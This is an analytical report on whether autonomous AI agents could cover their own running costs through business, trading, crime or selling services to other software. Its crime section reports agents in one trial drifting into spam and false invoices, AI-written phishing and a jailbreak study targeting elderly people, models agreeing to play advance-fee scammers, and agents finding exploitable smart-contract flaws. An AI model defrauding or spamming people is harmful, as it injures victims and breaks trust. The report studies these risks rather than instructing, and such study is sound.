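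One agent supposedly earned $8,000 a month. ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) reports that the agent only found potential customers and sent them 350 postcards. A human salesperson signed all 17 clients, and an existing marketing agency did the work. The agent used about $20 of tokens and $400 of postage, so if every client came from those postcards, finding each one cost about $25. That could be very useful to a marketing agency, but most of the $8,000 paid for work that people did. ClawBeat's article is an AI-generated summary of another post, so its details are uncertain.

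*How Our AI Agent Generated €76K in Revenue in 49 Days*, by Alexandrov, advertises a small computer for running OpenClaw and credits an agent with its sales. The agent runs 27 scheduled jobs, many of which post comments on Reddit, YouTube and LinkedIn. The computer sells for €549, so €76,000 in revenue is about 138 sales. People designed the product, and the hardware inside it costs money, so the agent could have contributed anywhere from almost none of the profit to most of it.

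Skyfall AI avoided having to find a first customer by buying three businesses that already had customers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one has risen 127.7% since the agents took over. At another, it is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business is too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

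This is probably the most encouraging evidence for agents as managers, though the figures come from Skyfall and cover revenue rather than profit. It is less encouraging for an agent without a sponsor, because in July Skyfall planned to spend up to $1 million on a single small business. That amount would cover the $20 daily budget for about 137 years.

### What stopped the agents

Token costs made the losses larger, but they were not the main reason the businesses failed. The table shows what four results would have been with free inference.

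| Trial | Revenue | Inference | Other spending | Result with free inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 hours | $0 | $347.50 | $99.50 | −$99.50 |
| Seven agents, 72 hours | $0 | $2,800 | $360 | −$360 |
| 15 businesses, 77 hours | $826 | Unpublished | $3,568 | −$2,742 |
| samiopenlife, 79 days | $50 | $2,370 | None reported | $50 |

The most common problem was a lack of customers. This was partly because some agents were blocked from places where they might have found buyers. GPT-5.6 Sol and samiopenlife were especially affected, and each lost access to several. But access alone was not enough to make a profit. The businesses in Andon Labs' trial could advertise, yet they paid more to attract each customer than the customer spent.

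An agent with no orders can save money by sleeping, and one with regular clients might do well to sleep between jobs. But Bottleneck Labs' agents had no clients, and they weren't looking for any while they slept. samiopenlife, by contrast, kept working and paying for tokens long after it had lost its chances to sell.

Bad pricing did the most damage in Project Vend, where people already wanted to buy things. Better tools and a rule about checking costs seem to have largely fixed the pricing problem. The trials did not show a similarly simple fix for a business that nobody has heard of.

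### How much the losses prove

Three days is a short time to start a business. Advertisers often lose money at first while they learn which searches bring in buyers, and a person with $300 and 72 hours might well earn nothing either. Andon Labs' trial also took place just before Christmas, and its rules banned unsolicited messages and any product that a customer could get by asking a chatbot. The permit-report business made four sales in 77 hours and might have become profitable if it had run longer.

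Longer trials give mixed support to this idea. Project Vend improved over several months, but people kept changing the agent's tools and instructions, so it did not improve through experience alone. Andon Market was still losing money after about five months. samiopenlife earned its only $50 in the second week and nothing in the next nine weeks.

Newer models could also do better. Developers have already replaced most of the models in Bottleneck Labs' trials, and Project Vend began with one from early 2025. This objection applies much less to Andon Labs' 15 businesses, which used the strongest public models of late 2026. Fable 5.2 sold things to strangers, which none of Bottleneck Labs' agents managed, but it also had a working way to advertise. The two trials were too different to show how much of the improvement came from the model.

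Even without these problems, there were only 23 attempts, eight by Bottleneck Labs' agents and 15 by Andon Labs' businesses, and none were profitable. If the attempts were independent, that record would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. At a success rate of 10%, a sponsor could fund ten attempts at about $450 each, the average cost in Bottleneck Labs' second trial, and expect one profitable agent for $4,500. The uncertainty is even greater because the attempts were not independent: the same few models ran many of the businesses and met similar obstacles.

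Public reports may overrepresent both large losses and large gains. An agent that spams strangers and loses hundreds of dollars makes a good story, and so does one that earns €76,000. An owner who sells the equipment has a further reason to publicize the earnings. A person whose agent earned $50 a day would have less reason to write about it, and publishing the details could destroy the profit, because anyone with access to the same model could copy the business. The absence of such agents from public reports is therefore only weak evidence that they do not exist.

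## Evidence on profits from financial and crypto trading

An agent that traded would not have to find customers, which was the hardest part of the business trials. A busy exchange nearly always has someone to take the other side of a trade, nobody has to approve the agent's work, and a crypto trade settles within minutes. Qu and colleagues list trading among the ways a self-funding agent might earn income. Some crypto agents issue their own tokens instead, but they still need to find buyers for them.

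### How much capital an agent needs

A trader's profit grows with its capital, while an agent's running costs stay roughly the same however much money it manages. To break even over a year, it needs

required return = 365 × daily cost / capital

| Capital | Return needed at $10 a day | Return needed at $20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 1,217% | 2,433% |
| $10,000 | 36.5% | 73% |
| $100,000 | 3.65% | 7.3% |
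| $1 million | 0.365% | 0.73% |

If an agent costs $10 a day to run and starts with $300, as each of Bottleneck Labs' agents did, it would have to earn twelve times its starting money in a year to cover that cost. With $1 million, the interest from almost any savings account would be enough. If a safe deposit pays 4%, about $91,000 would cover the cost indefinitely without any trading. Trading skill therefore matters mainly to agents that start with little money.

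### Where trading profits come from

An agent can profit from taking market risk. People who hold shares have historically earned a return, on average, for accepting losses in bad years. An agent can earn this return with a single purchase, so it pays little in fees and doesn't have to compete with faster traders. But the profit grows with the amount invested, and a skilled agent earns no more from this source than someone who buys shares and holds them for ten years.

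Mispricing is harder to profit from. The agent has to find something that is worth more or less than its price, and be right more often than the people it trades with. It also pays fees and the spread, the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller accepts. An agent that buys at 50 cents and can only sell at 48 loses 4% even if prices don't move. These costs wipe out the profit from small mispricings, and rivals with better data usually find the large ones first.

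The third source is speed, such as reacting to news before prices move. A language model takes seconds or minutes to decide, while trading firms' programs take a fraction of a second. An agent could write a fast program to trade for it, but it would be competing with firms that have better connections to the exchange and far more capital.

### Alpha Arena

The start-up Nof1 tested language models as traders in a contest called Alpha Arena. In the first season, which began on 18 October 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money for 17 days on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on whether a price will rise or fall. By borrowing money, they could bet up to 20 times their own stake, a ratio known as leverage. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models received prices and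 technical indicators every two to three minutes, but no news.

Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the returns, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the dollar amounts.

| Model | Return | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −$4,531 |
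| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −$6,267 |

Together the six lost $16,829, or 28% of their money. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees, about 43% of what it would have made without them. Gemini paid $1,331 and would have lost more than $4,300 even without fees. Qwen paid more although it made 43 trades to Gemini's 238, probably because it took much larger positions. Exchanges charge fees on the whole position, including the borrowed part. At a fee of 0.05% each way, opening and closing a position with tenfold leverage costs 1% of the trader's stake.

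Fees were an even bigger problem in Nof1's practice runs, where agents took tiny gains that the fees erased. Before the contest, Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer and larger trades, so the agents had some human help in the contest.

Sina points out that the season had no benchmark for what a trader could earn by buying and holding bitcoin. Leverage makes that comparison especially important. In an example that Nof1 published, Claude's account grew by 20% in under 16 hours while bitcoin rose 2.7%. All three of Claude's positions were leveraged bets on rising prices. The account finished the contest down 31%.

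Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money by 27 October, before losing most of the gain. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated traders that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by that date. If six random traders entered independently, at least one would match it 47% of the time. By the end of the contest, Ross found no model that had done better than the random traders.

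Nof1 also paid for inference. In the same example, Claude evaluated the market 443 times while it held a single bitcoin position. If each evaluation used 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, evaluating the market at that rate would cost about $81 a day on Claude Fable 5.2, $20 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $1 on GPT-6 Luna. Over 17 days, Sol would cost about $345, or most of DeepSeek's profit.

### Later seasons and other arenas

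Nof1's next round, Season 1.5, ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model had $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest, $320,000 in total across all models. One version had no special conditions, one imposed strict limits on losses, one showed models their rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage.

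Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 did best, returning 34.6% in the version that showed models their rivals' results and 12.1% across all four versions. It made 158 trades in its best run. Under the same instructions, Qwen made 1,418, although it had won the first season by trading rarely, so its first season was a poor guide to how it would trade in the next. Nof1 plans to add buy-and-hold comparisons to later experiments, but by late November 2026 it had not started Season 2.

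The pattern extends beyond Nof1. A Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading arenas. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them. Flat Circle's author, Jim Moran, thinks most of the contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He also expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, where they would have private research and better execution, but an agent without a sponsor would have neither.

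A more capable model may not fix this. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models live on US shares and a prediction market, and found that scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted trading results poorly. *When Agents Trade* (2025), which tested models live on shares and crypto, found that the software around the model affected returns more than the choice of model did. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and none of the contests described here included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

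Some evidence suggests that AI forecasting is improving. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha found that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025, its best result so far. The firm also found that models tend to improve with each release. But a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it, and rivals can buy access to the same model.

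### Real money on prediction markets

A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. For the last four weeks, the models also traded real money on a rival market, Polymarket.

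| Model | Kalshi, 57 days | Polymarket, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0.0% |

Prediction markets have no clear equivalent of buying and holding, because each contract expires, so the natural comparison is keeping the cash. Keeping the cash beat trading on Polymarket, where Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades and finished ahead of the other five models, after coming last on Kalshi.

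Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have done better on Polymarket because they could search the whole exchange for good bets, while on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list. The models also traded only about a third as often on Polymarket, which gave them fewer chances to lose money.

Grok 4.20's trial on Kalshi shows that early trading gains can be misleading. After 17 days of correct predictions, it was up 15.5%. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related bets lost at once, and it ended the trial down 20%. It won 52% of the bets it held to the end, but a trader who pays an average of 60 cents per contract has to win 60% of the time to break even.

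The models may have lost mainly because trading was expensive. They lost a combined $14,368 on Kalshi over 2,916 trades, or about $4.93 per trade. Spreads on prediction markets are often 2 to 5 cents, which is 4% to 10% of a 50-cent contract. If the average trade was worth about $100, spreads alone could account for the loss. The models also had trouble finding anyone to trade with at the price they wanted.

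Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made 6% on Polymarket, and the worst, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 10%. Three days is too short to mean much, and simulated orders always go through, unlike real ones.

### Why backtests look better than live trading

The live results are poor, and many claims that trading agents are profitable come instead from backtests, which run a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Backtests can unintentionally give a language model an unfair advantage, because its training data may cover the period being tested. For example, a model tested in 2026 on trades from March 2020 has already been trained on text about that month's crash. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites research in which models reproduced past values of the S&P 500 share index verbatim from their training data.

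*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured this effect by scoring each forecast for how likely the model was to remember what happened next, then checking whether higher-scoring forecasts were more accurate. If the model were only reasoning from the supplied text, its accuracy should not depend on the score. For forecasts of companies' investment spending, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score made the model's forecast about 12% more predictive. For both investment spending and share returns, the link between score and accuracy disappeared for events after the model's training data ended. The paper concludes that memory explains a meaningful share of the model's apparent skill, though not necessarily all of it.

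Ignoring trading costs can be just as misleading. In the same study, before the cutoff, a one-step rise in the model's rating of a headline was associated with a 0.21% higher next-day return. Even if all of that gain came from reasoning, a trader who paid a total of 0.21% to open and close each position would keep none of it.

The choice of test data can also make a strategy look better than it is. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of language models' apparent advantage vanished when an earlier framework, FINSABER, controlled for look-ahead bias, where later information leaks into a test, and for survivorship bias. A test has survivorship bias if it includes only companies that still exist, so the agent can never buy one that went bankrupt. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* reports a related problem with futures-trading agents.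 When testers picked validation days at random instead of in order, scores exceeded those on a private test by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs. Neighbouring days resemble each other, so an agent that has seen Monday and Wednesday can guess much of what happened on Tuesday.

Reporting only the best of many backtests also overstates profits. Suppose an agent backtests 100 strategies overnight, each with a true average return of zero and a standard deviation of 20% a year. The best of them will typically show a gain of about 50% over one year, and the agent may well mistake that luck for a profitable strategy. Longmore (2026) warns in *Brave New Backtest* that AI makes attractive backtests trivially easy to produce, which leads to more false discoveries.

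According to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money betting on a re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League season, although they may have seen the results in training.

### Who makes money on Polymarket

Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can count winners and losers. Its users trade with one another, not with the platform (*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, 2026), so before fees, one account's gain is another's loss.

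*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports that the study covered 2.4 million users and that 69% of accounts lost money. On those figures, the top 1% of profitable users would be at most about 7,400 accounts, or 0.3% of the total. Press coverage quoted by Slashdot reports that about 1,200 people made $591 million, more than half the profits.

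Many of the big winners probably use software. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that about 5% of wallets behaved like bots and produced 75% of trading volume. Together these wallets made $131 million, but 823 of them made over $100,000 each, or at least $82 million in total. That leaves at most $49 million for all the others. If Bloomberg's count covered about as many accounts as Akey and colleagues' study, there were roughly 120,000 bot-like wallets, and the wallets outside those 823 averaged no more than about $400 each, enough to run an agent for 40 days at $10 a day. These figures do not separate language-model agents from ordinary trading programs, and one person can own several wallets.

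Concentrated profits don't by themselves show that the top traders are skilled, because if a few accounts place most of the money, a few accounts will make most of the profits even when everyone is guessing. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation, a measure of the money people put in. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well one month were only modestly more likely to do well the next, and that this pattern could reflect which accounts remained in the sample.

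The study found one clear difference between successful and unsuccessful traders. Successful traders mostly post limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to accept it. Unsuccessful ones mostly use market orders, which accept the price already on offer. A trader who offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 earns the 4-cent spread if both orders fill, and the traders using market orders pay it. The agents in Prediction Arena could place only immediate orders, so they had to trade on the side that usually loses money.

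Limit orders might have helped the agents, but the agents acted only every 15 to 45 minutes. If news broke in between, a faster trader could accept an agent's outdated offer before the agent withdrew it. To earn the spread safely, an agent would need a separate program that watches the market constantly.

Arbitrage on Polymarket also favours programs. If the two sides of a bet cost 48 and 49 cents, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) counted about $39.6 million of profit from opportunities of this general kind. But *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) stresses that a price gap is useful only if enough contracts are available at those prices. If only 50 pairs are on sale at 97 cents, buying them all earns $1.50, less than the cost of a few decisions by an expensive model.

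### How long a record has to be

An agent's trading record mixes skill with luck, and luck fades slowly. If yearly returns have a standard deviation σ, also called volatility, the average over T years still has a typical error of σ/√T. A common rule is to believe in an average return μ above the benchmark only when it is at least twice that error. Rearranged, the rule gives the years of trading required:

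T = (2σ / μ)²

The table applies it to an agent that has $10,000 and costs of $10 a day, and earns exactly the 36.5% a year needed to cover them. It compares this with keeping the cash.

| Volatility per year | Record needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years |
| 5% | 27 days |

Leveraged crypto trading belongs near the top of the table, or even above it. At 100% annual volatility, luck alone typically moves an account by about 22% in 17 days, which is almost exactly what Qwen made in Alpha Arena. The best of six traders with no skill and no costs would be expected to gain about 27%. The winner of a larger contest should have to pass a stricter test. With 32 accounts, the winner's return should be about three times its typical error instead of twice, which lengthens the track record needed from 30 years to 67.

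No model stays in use for nearly that long, and an agent with $10,000 and volatile returns could easily run out of money first. For a strategy with steady returns, such as arbitrage or earning the spread, a few months of audited accounts could be enough if they include losing trades and inference costs.

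## Evidence on income from scams and other crime

A new agent usually lacks the capital to trade and the customers to run an honest business. Crime might require less of both. A fraudster does not need good reviews, and a method that fails 99 times in 100 can still be profitable if each attempt costs little enough. Whether crime would be profitable for an agent depends on how much of the victims' money the agent could spend and how many attempts it could make before someone stopped it.

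### What victims lose

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.877 billion in losses that victims reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Investment fraud was the largest category, at $8.65 billion. Business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money, was second, at $3.05 billion. There were 24,768 complaints of it, with an average loss of about $123,000.

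Many victims never report their losses. According to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, including unreported losses. That is more than nine times the FBI's total for 2025.

But a victim's loss is usually larger than the criminal's income. Banks freeze some of the money before anyone can withdraw it (58% in the 3,900 cases that the FBI's recovery team took up), and launderers keep part of the rest. Launderers handled over $82 billion of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). When a fraudster charges a victim for help in recovering stolen money, the loss in the FBI's figure may also include the original theft. Criminal groups must also pay staff and suppliers out of their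 income.

The FBI links only $893 million of the losses to AI, including $30.3 million from business email fraud. It counts a loss as AI-related when the complaint mentions AI, so the figure leaves out victims who did not notice that AI was used. The figure may also include scams that only advertised an AI product. It does not show whether an agent ran the scam or a person used a chatbot to write the emails.

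### The share that would pay for 1,000 agents

At $20 a day each, 1,000 agents cost $7.3 million a year. The share of business email fraud they would need is

share = yearly running costs / (victims' losses × fraction the agents keep)

The table also shows the result at $133 a day, the average inference bill in Bottleneck Labs' second trial.

| Fraction kept | Share needed at $20 a day | Share needed at $133 a day |
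|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24% | 1.6% |
| Half | 0.48% | 3.2% |
| A tenth | 2.4% | 16% |

The market for scams and other crime is clearly large enough to cover agents' running costs, but its size is weak evidence that agents could win a share of it. Legal markets are also large, and Andon Labs' 15 businesses still failed.

The income would also be very uneven. If the agents kept everything, 0.24% would be about 59 cases of average size a year. Each agent would then succeed once every 17 years on average, and nearly all would run out of money before succeeding. They could pool their income, and Qu and colleagues describe copies of an agent sharing one wallet. But whoever controlled that wallet could cut off every copy at once.

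### Profit per phishing email

The best-known attempt to set cost against return is from 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, on 101 volunteers. About 54% of those who received a fully AI-written email clicked, the same as for emails by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary spam. The economic part of the study amounts to

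profit per email = click rate × conversion rate × payoff − cost

The cost was about 5 cents, 4 for the model and 1 for sending. The other inputs were assumptions. The payoff of $136 came from industry estimates. The study found no credible criminal figures for the conversion rate, the chance that a click leads to money, so it used rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% from legitimate marketing.

On these assumptions, AI phishing was profitable in most cases. It would recover its estimated development cost of $16,120 after targeting 2,859 to 54,123 people, depending on the conversion rate. The study left out the time needed to turn a click into money and, by its own account, probably overestimated the profits.

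A follow-up study found a much lower click rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of the emails (4.5%) got clicks. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later emails came from templates and went to a different group of people, but they show how much the result depends on the click rate.

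The table below applies the 2024 formula to both click rates, leaving out human time and development costs. It adds a third rate, 0.39%, the share of emails in Bottleneck Labs' second trial that brought a visitor.

| Click rate | Profit at 0.6% conversion | At 2.35% | At 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 39 cents | $1.67 | $5.73 |
| 4.5% | −1 cent | 9 cents | 43 cents |
| 0.39% | −5 cents | −4 cents | −1 cent |

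*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives a lower cost for generating an email, 0.2 to 0.4 cents, but using it would improve each figure in the table by less than 4 cents.

The cost of running a whole agent matters more. Bottleneck Labs' agents used roughly $1 of inference per email, because they also browsed, planned and built things to sell. At that cost, only two of the nine cases in the table would be profitable, both at the 53.8% click rate.

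### The price of a conversation

Longer scams need someone to talk to the victim, sometimes for weeks. Human groups do this effectively, but *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes their operations as expensive, complex and increasingly vulnerable to police. A model that could hold these conversations would remove much of the cost.

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured the cost of running a small scam in which the buyer pays a fee of $35 or $70 in advance. Ten current models each played both seller and buyer, in a total of 1,200 conversations. The buyer paid in 61% of them. The conversations cost $18.12 in total, or about 2.5 cents per payment.

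Refusals varied widely between models. Grok 4.7 refused every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to be paid only on delivery, which left the buyer's money safe. But four of the cheapest models refused only once in 480 conversations. Safeguards can still matter for other kinds of help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai et al., 2026) found that they had a significant effect on how much useful information models gave would-be fraudsters.

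The 61% figure is almost no evidence of how real victims would respond, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. The cost figure is more useful, but it covers only the conversation. A real scam also needs a listing, an account that moderators don't delete, and a way to move the money. Squire concludes that models are limited by willingness rather than capability. That may be true of the conversation, but Squire didn't test the other steps.

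### Criminal groups that buy AI tools

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has data on real scams. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, its head of cyber threat intelligence (Burns Koven, 2026) compared scams whose wallets had paid sellers of AI tools with scams that had no such visible payments.

| | Linked to AI sellers | No visible link |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
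| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Even the lower daily figure would pay for about 26 agents at $20 a day each. But people run these operations, and the figures are revenue rather than profit. The median also leaves out scams that never received a payment, because Chainalysis has nothing to trace. Most of a new agent's scams might fail this way.

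It is also doubtful that AI caused the difference. Large, well-organised groups are more likely to buy every kind of tool. According to the same testimony, scams using bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. Ratios that large probably reflect differences between the buyers more than the effects of the tools. The comparison group must include some scams that used AI but paid for it in ways Chainalysis cannot see. Chainalysis sells its tracing services to governments and businesses, so it benefits when scams look large and traceable.

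The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* concludes from the data that AI-linked groups reach more people and persuade more of them. The figures support the claim about reach better. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked groups mostly collected more payments rather than larger ones.

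### A search for flaws that barely covered its cost

Stealing money by exploiting faulty software doesn't require persuading a victim. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes measured how much this kind of theft might earn. They studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically, and ran every test in a simulation so that nobody lost anything.

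In one test, agents checked 2,849 recent smart contracts with no known flaws. An agent running on GPT-5 found two flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and its inference cost $3,476. That is $1.22 per contract checked, or $1,738 per flaw found, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw. The total profit of $218 would run an agent that costs $20 a day for about 11 days.

The search needed the money from both flaws to break even. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so finding it alone would have meant a loss of nearly $1,000. Someone else rescued the money at risk from that flaw while the researchers were still arranging to protect it. A real attacker used the smaller flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

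The supply of targets was limited too. The contracts came from six months of activity on one blockchain, and the researchers had excluded those holding little money. Over that period, the two flaws were worth about $20 a day, just enough to run one agent before counting the cost of the search. That figure excludes any flaws that others had already exploited, so a faster agent might have found more.

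Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall, because agents can learn to skip unpromising contracts and newer models need fewer tokens. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70%. A 70% cut in the search cost would have raised the profit from $218 to about $2,650. But rivals can use the same models, and an owner can check a contract before putting any money in it.

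The same study gives a much larger figure, $4.6 million, for contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2025. Xiao and colleagues chose those contracts because they were known to be faulty, so the figure leaves out the cost of finding them. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the value, so an agent that depended on finds like these might have to pay for a very long search before earning anything.

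### Comparing crime with honest work

Crime has an advantage over honest work when attempts are cheap, because few of them need to succeed. Suppose a conversation costs 1.5 cents, the average in Squire's study, and the agent keeps half of the $35 each victim pays. It breaks even if about one attempt in 1,200 succeeds. In the earlier example, where an agent earned $20 for each honest job it completed and lost $50 for each failure, it had to succeed more than 71% of the time to profit.

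That advantage shrinks quickly if the agent keeps losing its accounts. Suppose each new account costs $5 and lasts for 113 messages, as one email subscription did in Bottleneck Labs' trial. The agent then needs one success in about 300 attempts. At the 0.39% visitor rate above, about six in seven visitors would have to pay.

Defenders can raise the threshold further. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* describes AI agents that pose as victims to gather information about scammers, and predicts an arms race between the two sides. Even if nine out of ten replies came from these decoys, a genuine reply would cost a scammer only about 15 cents. Losing payment accounts because of what the decoys learned could cost much more. Warnings to victims also reduce scammers' income. In 2025, the FBI told 3,780 people that they were caught in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and it estimates that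 this saved them $226 million.

Low running costs also help an agent less in crime than in freelancing, where a client may choose it because it charges less than a person. Victims don't choose scammers by their costs. Low costs do let an agent make more attempts, but established groups can buy the same tokens and already have accounts, staff and launderers.

None of these studies followed an agent from its first message to receiving money it could spend. The closest thing to a live test happened by accident, when agents in Bottleneck Labs' honest-income trial drifted into sending spam and false invoices. They earned nothing, though some invoices might have brought in money if the company had not cancelled them. For now, the evidence that AI makes crime cheaper for people is stronger than the evidence that an agent could pay its own running costs through crime without human help.

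## Payment records of services sold by agents

An agent that can't attract human customers could try selling to other software. A program that needs market data or a code check can find a service in an online catalogue and pay for a single use, without seeing an advertisement. Many of these payments are public, so researchers can count them without relying on what agents' owners choose to publish.

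### How software pays software

The most widely used system for such payments is x402, a set of rules that attaches a payment to a web request. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code in the web's technical standards that hardly anyone had used. A purchase takes five steps:

1. The buyer's program asks a server for something, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, for example one cent.
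3. The program signs a permission to move one cent out of its wallet, attaches it and repeats the request.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles the payment, checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and usually pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found that 99.6% of payments by value were in USDC, a stablecoin (a crypto token pegged to the dollar). The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025, and much of the activity is on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase also developed.

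Card payments are too expensive for sales of a few cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives Stripe's standard US online fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a seller would lose 29 cents on a one-cent sale. According to Chainalysis figures reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026), more than 87% of x402 payments on Base are for less than 10 cents. A crypto wallet also doesn't require the identity checks that ordinary payment companies make.

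Developers typically fund the buying agents' wallets. An agent that covered its running costs from x402 sales would therefore depend on other agents' sponsors, though it would have no sponsor of its own.

### Seventy-eight cents a month

AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* gives the broadest picture of what these services might earn. On 2 December 2026, the site listed 209,021 services and had usage figures for 96,056 of them. Over the previous 30 days, those services had received 3.15 million calls, worth $74,931 at their list prices:

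$74,931 / 96,056 = $0.78 per service per month

The average service had about 33 calls worth 2.4 cents each, or about 78 cents in total. An agent running around the clock on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the earlier price table, would use about $9 of tokens a month at the pace of Anthropic's example session. At the low running cost that Qu and colleagues mention, a dollar an hour, 78 cents would pay for 47 minutes.

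A service could save money by running a model only when a call comes in. If each call read 10,000 tokens and wrote 1,000, Luna would cost 0.15 cents per call, leaving 2.25 of the 2.4 cents in revenue. But if the service also paid $5 a month for a small server, it would need about 220 calls a month to break even, nearly seven times the average. Like the agents selling to people, it would have too few customers.

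Most services did even worse than the average. The top service, listed as "Resource", accounted for $36,668, or 49% of the total value. The top three accounted for 75%, and the other 96,053 services averaged 19 cents each. One service, X Pay, also accounted for 69.5% of the payments that AgentMarketIndex observed in the latest week.

Actual earnings could be much lower than these figures, because AgentMarketIndex multiplies calls by list prices, so a free or discounted call counts at full price. Its *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* states that the site has no payment receipts for any individual service. Between 26 November and 5 December, AgentMarketIndex's estimate of total value rose 48%, to $87,487, while calls rose only 10%. The average value per call rose to 90 cents, which does not change the comparison with running costs.

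The call counts may also be inflated. In July, x402station (2026), a small tracker, compared the usage figures in Coinbase's catalogue with its own tests of the services. It marked 13.4% of the calls as suspicious, for example because nearly all of a busy service's calls came from one or two payers.

### One seller can have thousands of listings

The average per service understates what the average seller makes, because one seller can list many services. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the 25,163 listings in Coinbase's catalogue shared only 811 payment addresses, about 31 listings each. If AgentMarketIndex's catalogue had the same ratio, the average seller would make about $24 a month. That would cover Luna's tokens, but only 4% of the $600 a month in the illustrative budget.

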